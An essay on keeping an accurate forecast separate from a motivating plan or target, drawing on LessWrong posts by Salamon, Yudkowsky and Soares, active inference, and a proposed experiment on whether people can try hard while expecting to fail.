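A writer who estimates her chance of finishing at 30% still has to write. If Zhang and Fishbach are right about counteractive optimism, an honest estimate may make her write less. Several contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, think she can avoid this by keeping an accurate forecast for making arrangements and a separate plan or target to work from.

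If this works, it changes her response function. When her chance of success rose steadily with her confidence (0.2 + 0.6p), an accurate belief gave her a 50% chance and certainty gave her 80%. Suppose she learned to work as she would if she were certain of success, whatever she thought of the odds. Her chance would then be 80% at every value of p, so a forecast of 80% would be accurate. Her effort has to stay high as well as stop depending on her forecast, because if she stopped caring, her chance might be 20% at every value of p.

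### Bets and pledges

In *Believing In*, Salamon (2024) describes an early test session at CFAR, an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, where volunteers had to write down something they believed. She expected predictions, but they wrote things like "kindness" and "the environment". At the time she thought they didn't know what beliefs were. She now thinks they had something else in mind that is just as useful.

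In her account, predicting something is like betting on an outcome that your belief doesn't affect. Believing in something is like backing a project on Kickstarter, a website where projects go ahead only if people pledge enough money. If enough guests believe in turning a party into a dance party, somebody puts on music and it becomes one. To finish a book, a novelist needs similar support from herself on hundreds of later days.

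"I believe in this novel" then means roughly that the novel will be worth the work people put into it, or that the speaker is putting in her own. Wanting a novel to exist is a good reason to work on it, even though wanting something, such as sunshine, is no reason to predict it. A commitment also has a strength rather than a probability. Salamon's example is Bob, who is deeply committed to his new bakery and will probably keep going through a lot of hardship, though he won't be very surprised if it fails.

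Evidence still matters to Bob. If his plans assume 200 customers a day, he needs a realistic idea of how long it takes to serve them and how long a queue they'll put up with. He can also lose faith in the bakery after seeing how it does.

One commenter on *Believing In* thought that all this was just an ordinary belief that a project is worth the effort, plus a public commitment to it. That seems right, but it doesn't undermine Salamon's proposal, because a project can be worth the effort even if it will probably fail. Suppose a finished article is worth 10 to a writer and the effort subtracts 2. A 30% chance of finishing makes the attempt worth 3 − 2 = 1. She can believe in her article in this sense and keep her forecast at 30%.

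The commenter also thought that telling yourself "I'll get this done in three hours" was just motivated thinking. Whether it is depends on how you use the three-hour figure.

### Aiming at three hours and expecting ten

The three hours come from Salamon's example of a difficult email. She aims to write it in that time, though she expects such an email to take ten hours on average.

Writing the email involves many small decisions, such as whether a word is good enough or a paragraph needs rewriting. With a target, she can judge roughly how long to spend on each one. Without it, she might spend several minutes on an unimportant sentence and then rush the ones that matter. The email takes three hours if nobody phones and she doesn't discover that she is confused about something. Three hours is a poor forecast because she is much more likely to be delayed than to finish early.

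Some invented figures show how both numbers can be right:

| What happens | Chance | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 40% | 3 |
| She has to rewrite one part | 30% | 8 |
| She has to rethink the main idea | 20% | 16 |
| She has to start again | 10% | 32 |

Three hours is the most likely result, but the average is 10, and she takes longer than three hours 60% of the time.

Suppose the email has 30 sentences. With a target of three hours, she can spend six minutes on each. If she aimed at ten hours because that is her forecast, she could spend 20 minutes on each, and she would use up the whole ten hours before anything had gone wrong. The setbacks, which add seven hours on average, would still come, and the email would take about 17. (This assumes that working slowly doesn't prevent any setbacks. It might, if she noticed her confusion sooner.)

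So she should use her three-hour plan to decide how long to spend on a sentence, and her ten-hour forecast to decide whether to start before dinner or when to promise a reply. The two are easy to confuse because both are natural answers to "How long will it take?"

Salamon has another reason for aiming at things she doesn't expect. When she starts a blog post whose ideas she hasn't worked out, she can't picture the finished post accurately. She can only decide whether to work towards a rough picture for a while and then revise it. She can believe in that picture without expecting the post to match it, because believing in it means expecting the work to be useful.

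### Learning to try when one expects to lose

Rioux argues that a person can resolve to do something without believing she will succeed. Salamon further claims that she can try just as hard without that belief.

She says she learned this partly by playing difficult games for about 20 hours. She tried to keep playing to win while knowing that she would probably lose, until her forecast no longer affected how fully she could try. She thinks this was hard at first because missing a target hurt her ego, and she shrank from that. It would have been easier if she had thought of the target as a useful basis for her work rather than a claim about what would happen.

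This could explain why an honest forecast might make someone work less hard. If the writer treats "finished by Friday" as a claim about what sort of person she is, trying hard and failing is humiliating. Once she learns she'll probably fail, she can avoid that humiliation by not trying hard.

But fear of humiliation can also be useful. A writer who can't bear to miss another deadline may work until midnight on Thursday, but if missing it no longer hurts, she may go to bed instead. Games are also an easy place to learn to work wholeheartedly towards an unlikely target, because someone who has sat down to play has little to do except play. The writer's main problem on Thursday is sitting down to work at all, and this skill won't help her until she does.

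Someone could also use the word "target" to excuse an ordinary exaggeration. Salamon suggests a test for this, using the example of a company director who is asking people for money or effort. The test is whether his words would still persuade them if they could see how he had arrived at them. They would if he has found a plan that deserves their effort, but not if he is deceiving them.

The writer can apply the same test to herself. She can look at her record, say "I'm working towards Friday, though I usually miss", and still have a target to work towards. If the Friday target motivates her only while she avoids looking at her record, it is also a motivated forecast.

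### Plans that feel like predictions

Salamon's targets last for hours or weeks, but something similar may happen within seconds. In his December 2025 post *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky explains how he copes with what he sees as the approaching end of the world, caused by AI. One of his methods is simply to decide to stay sane, which he illustrates with a trick for getting out of bed.

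Yudkowsky turns his attention to the part of his mind that seems to hold his next movements, puts in an image of himself getting up, and lets it happen a few seconds later. He thinks the image is really a plan, even though it feels like a prediction, because it is meant to control what he does. He can therefore replace it without changing his view of how likely he is to get up.

Suppose the trick works on six mornings out of ten. The image simply shows him getting up, with no probability attached, but he would presumably use the 60% if somebody offered him a bet. That is a reason to call the image a plan, and it separates his view from Velleman's, on which intending to get up is a belief that makes itself true.

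Yudkowsky also has a rule he calls the epistemic-instrumental firewall, which keeps "factual questions absolutely separated from the consequences of believing things". Under this rule, the writer may raise her forecast because she cancelled Thursday's dinner, which is evidence that she'll finish, but not because a higher forecast would help her work. She can still use her forecast when she plans, for example by turning down a second article.

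He scorns people who deliberately adopt self-fulfilling beliefs, a practice some of them call "hyperstition". He thinks it is lying to oneself and damages a person's judgement about facts. He admits that it sometimes works. People who persuade themselves that their beliefs come true may start to expect success, and this expectation can replace the image that controls what they do. But the new image is then what produces the success, and they could have changed the image without the false belief.

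This is a good argument for anyone who can change the image directly, but Yudkowsky doubts that many people can. He expects almost nobody to recognise what he is describing, and warns readers not to go looking for something that might fit. Someone who can't find any such image may only be able to use the method by holding a false belief.

The rule also seems to give James's climber no help. FixDT would let him choose between two accurate beliefs by their results, but the rule forbids this. Yudkowsky could reply that the climber should choose a plan instead. The climber would picture himself landing, jump as someone with that picture in mind would, and forecast success because he knows he'll jump that way. This works if picturing the landing steadies his feet, whatever he forecasts.

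The method applies less clearly to a week's work. The writer can picture herself opening a file, which is one movement, but finishing by Friday takes thousands of movements and help from several other people. Yudkowsky's main use for the method does cover longer periods, though. He thinks that someone who keeps repeating that it would be natural to go mad under stress may turn the thought into an instruction. "I always leave it until Thursday" might have the same effect on our writer. But it also roughly matches her record, so she needs the sentence when she makes a forecast on Monday and would do better without it when she sits down to work on Tuesday.

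### Large plans

Yudkowsky insists that prediction and planning are different kinds of mental work, even if the human brain mixes them up. His example is Deep Blue, a chess computer that kept them completely separate and played very well.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post partly disagreed. Someone with three options can predict the results of each and pick the best. But nobody can do this for every possible blog post, so a blogger has to plan in pieces. To decide whether to write for readers like Alice or Bob, she needs to predict whether the post will include a certain idea. Later, when she considers that idea, she decides whether to include it. The commenter described switching between treating each piece as a choice and treating it as a fact to predict.

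Another commenter added that these questions form loops. How ambitious a project should be affects what to work on first, and the early work helps people judge how ambitious it should be.

Our writer has this problem on Monday when she considers phoning an economist. The call is worth making only if the article will have a section on costs, and she won't decide that until Wednesday. So she estimates a 70% chance that she'll include it and makes the call. On Wednesday, she should decide based on whether the section would improve the article, not on her 70% estimate.

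A chess program can avoid this difficulty by calculating as if it will play the best move it can find on its next turn. The writer can't assume she will make the best choice she can find on Thursday. She has to predict some of her choices before she makes them, so she can't permanently sort her thoughts into plans and forecasts.

### Moving by predicting

Yudkowsky thinks the brain uses predictive machinery for control by an accident of evolution. He compares this to the body's use of superoxide, a dangerously reactive by-product of metabolism, as a chemical signal. Supporters of active inference think it is no accident, because in their theory everything the brain does reduces the mismatch between what it expects and what it senses.

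You can reduce a mismatch between what you predict and what you sense by changing the prediction or by acting to make it true. If you expect to see a cat and see a dog, you change your expectation. When you raise your arm, your brain predicts the signals your joints would send if the arm were already up. Because the arm is still down, the prediction is wrong, and your muscles correct the error by lifting the arm.

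We usually explain actions by a belief and a desire. A rat pulls a lever because it wants food and believes the lever will bring it. Active inference replaces both with expectations. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press say they think a principle like this could unify the study of the mind with the rest of natural science, but leaves important parts of thought and behaviour unexplained.

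If beliefs and desires are the same kind of thing, it might be hard to keep a plan separate from a forecast. A commenter on *A simple argument for trying less hard* finds that not getting what he wants feels much like being surprised, and that it is very hard to distinguish what we want from what we believe. Someone points out in reply that "I expect you to" can express either a desire or a belief.

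Active inference doesn't have to merge the two, however. Another commenter on *Believing In* described a version with one set of probabilities for what the agent predicts and another for what it prefers. The agent acts to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they become more different.

Suppose the writer's preferences give finishing a "probability" of 0.95. On Thursday, she predicts a 50% chance of finishing if she writes and 10% if she goes for a walk. The divergence is

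0.5 ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05) ≈ 0.83

if she writes. The same calculation with 0.1 and 0.9 gives about 2.38 if she walks, so she writes. Both of her forecasts can be perfectly accurate. The 0.95 looks like overconfidence, but it only represents how much she wants to finish, and it would make no sense to give it a Brier score.

A thermostat has a setting and a temperature reading, which correspond to the plan and the forecast, and it works only if neither is changed to match the other. If it is set to 21 degrees and the room is at 17, the heating stays on because the numbers differ. If the thermometer read 21 whatever the temperature, the heating would go off, much as a writer who is sure she'll finish might take Tuesday off. If you lowered the setting to 17, the heating would also go off, much as she might stop trying because she usually fails.

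So the theory is compatible with Salamon's proposal and may support it, but it doesn't address how well people keep the numbers separate. An expectation about where your arm will be in half a second is also very different from a belief about what you'll do by Friday. Evidence about how people move their arms can't show that they finish articles by predicting that they will.

### False beliefs in a compartment

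A more radical suggestion is to use false beliefs on purpose and limit the damage. In *Dark Arts of Rationality*, Soares (2014) observed that people can't simply decide to be motivated. He found that some beliefs he knew to be false made him more productive, and he kept them in what he called mental compartments. He acted on them when he needed to and didn't fully believe them the rest of the time.

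One compartment was "Nothing is Beyond My Grasp". In general, he thought it moderately likely that he could understand any idea a human had ever had, given enough time. Inside the compartment he was 100% certain, which made it easier to face technical problems far beyond his understanding.

Another was "My Willpower Does Not Deplete". Soares accepted the theory that self-control runs down with use, which later experiments have called into question. But he had noticed that he sometimes mistook mild tiredness for depleted willpower. Telling himself that his willpower never ran out prevented many of these mistakes, though he still rested when he was really tired. The more accurate "My Willpower is Not Depleted Yet" worked less well for him.

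He also described a stronger technique, which he didn't recommend. He kept a gut feeling that disaster from AI was at most 15 years away, while consciously believing in a much wider range of possibilities. He warned that this could cause guilt, intense stress and a lot of inner conflict. Even the milder technique had drawbacks, and he advised people to check the beliefs in their compartments against their real ones and keep them from spreading beyond those compartments.

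A belief used for motivation can leak into decisions that need an accurate forecast. Suppose the writer tells herself "I always finish" to get started, and just then the editor rings to offer a second article. She accepts it, though judging by her record she should decline. One commenter suggested using the false beliefs only while wearing a silly hat, or something less conspicuous such as an amulet, to make it clear when to stop. Similarly, the writer could avoid ever answering the editor from her writing desk.

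Soares's compartments may not have contained beliefs at all. He said that he acted as if he held them, which sounds like Bratman's idea of accepting something for a practical purpose. If he would never have bet on them or made arrangements that relied on them, they were much closer to Salamon's targets than to false forecasts. Another commenter thought that Soares had misdescribed his own methods. The commenter said that a musician who works better by treating good music as an end in itself, and not as a route to fame, has stopped thinking about fame while she practises but hasn't fooled herself about her goals.

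Soares now disclaims the post in an opening note, where he says that people can get all the same benefits without compromising their beliefs. The note doesn't explain how, so it adds only his testimony to the case for separating plans from forecasts.

### Testing whether people can do it

Nearly all the evidence for the proposal is testimony of this kind. Salamon mentions two other people who learned something similar, though each thinks about it differently, and she asks readers for their own experiences. People who practised for 20 hours and made no progress have less reason to reply. People also cannot judge their own effort very exactly. A player who expects to lose may feel she is trying her hardest, yet stop thinking about each move a little sooner than she would if she expected to win.

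An experiment could measure this. Participants would solve puzzles in timed rounds, each with a target, for a fixed payment per puzzle. Reaching the target would earn nothing extra, so knowing it was out of reach would not change their financial reason to work. In half the rounds, chosen at random, the researchers would truthfully tell participants how rarely people like them reached that target, for example 10% of the time. Participants would make a forecast before every round.

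Beforehand, half of the participants would spend 20 hours on hard games, practising what Salamon describes. The others would play the same games for as long without being told anything about targets, since playing hard games might itself make people more persistent. The results would distinguish several possibilities:

| If this is true | Forecasts after seeing the odds | Puzzles solved after seeing the odds |
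|---|---|---|
| People can't separate effort from forecast | Lower in both groups | Fewer in both groups |
| People can learn to | Lower in both groups | Fewer only without the training |
| People can already do it | Lower in both groups | No fewer in either group |
| The training teaches people to ignore the odds | Lower only without the training | Fewer only without the training |

The forecasts matter because trained people might keep working hard only by refusing to believe what they had read. For Salamon's claim to hold, they must accept the odds and still work just as hard.

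Suppose that seeing the odds lowers untrained people's scores by 0.3 standard deviations, that training removes the whole effect, and that each person's scores in the two kinds of round correlate at 0.8. The researchers would need about 70 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That means 2,800 hours of games, which is expensive but possible. Even a clear success wouldn't show whether the skill lasts through several days of unpleasant work, so a second experiment should use a longer task and count the hours people put in.

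The writer could also run a small version on herself. Each Monday she would toss a coin to decide whether to reread her record and write down a forecast before starting work, and at the end of the week she would add up her writing hours. If her hours normally vary by about four from week to week, twenty weeks would probably be enough to detect a difference of five hours a week, but not two.
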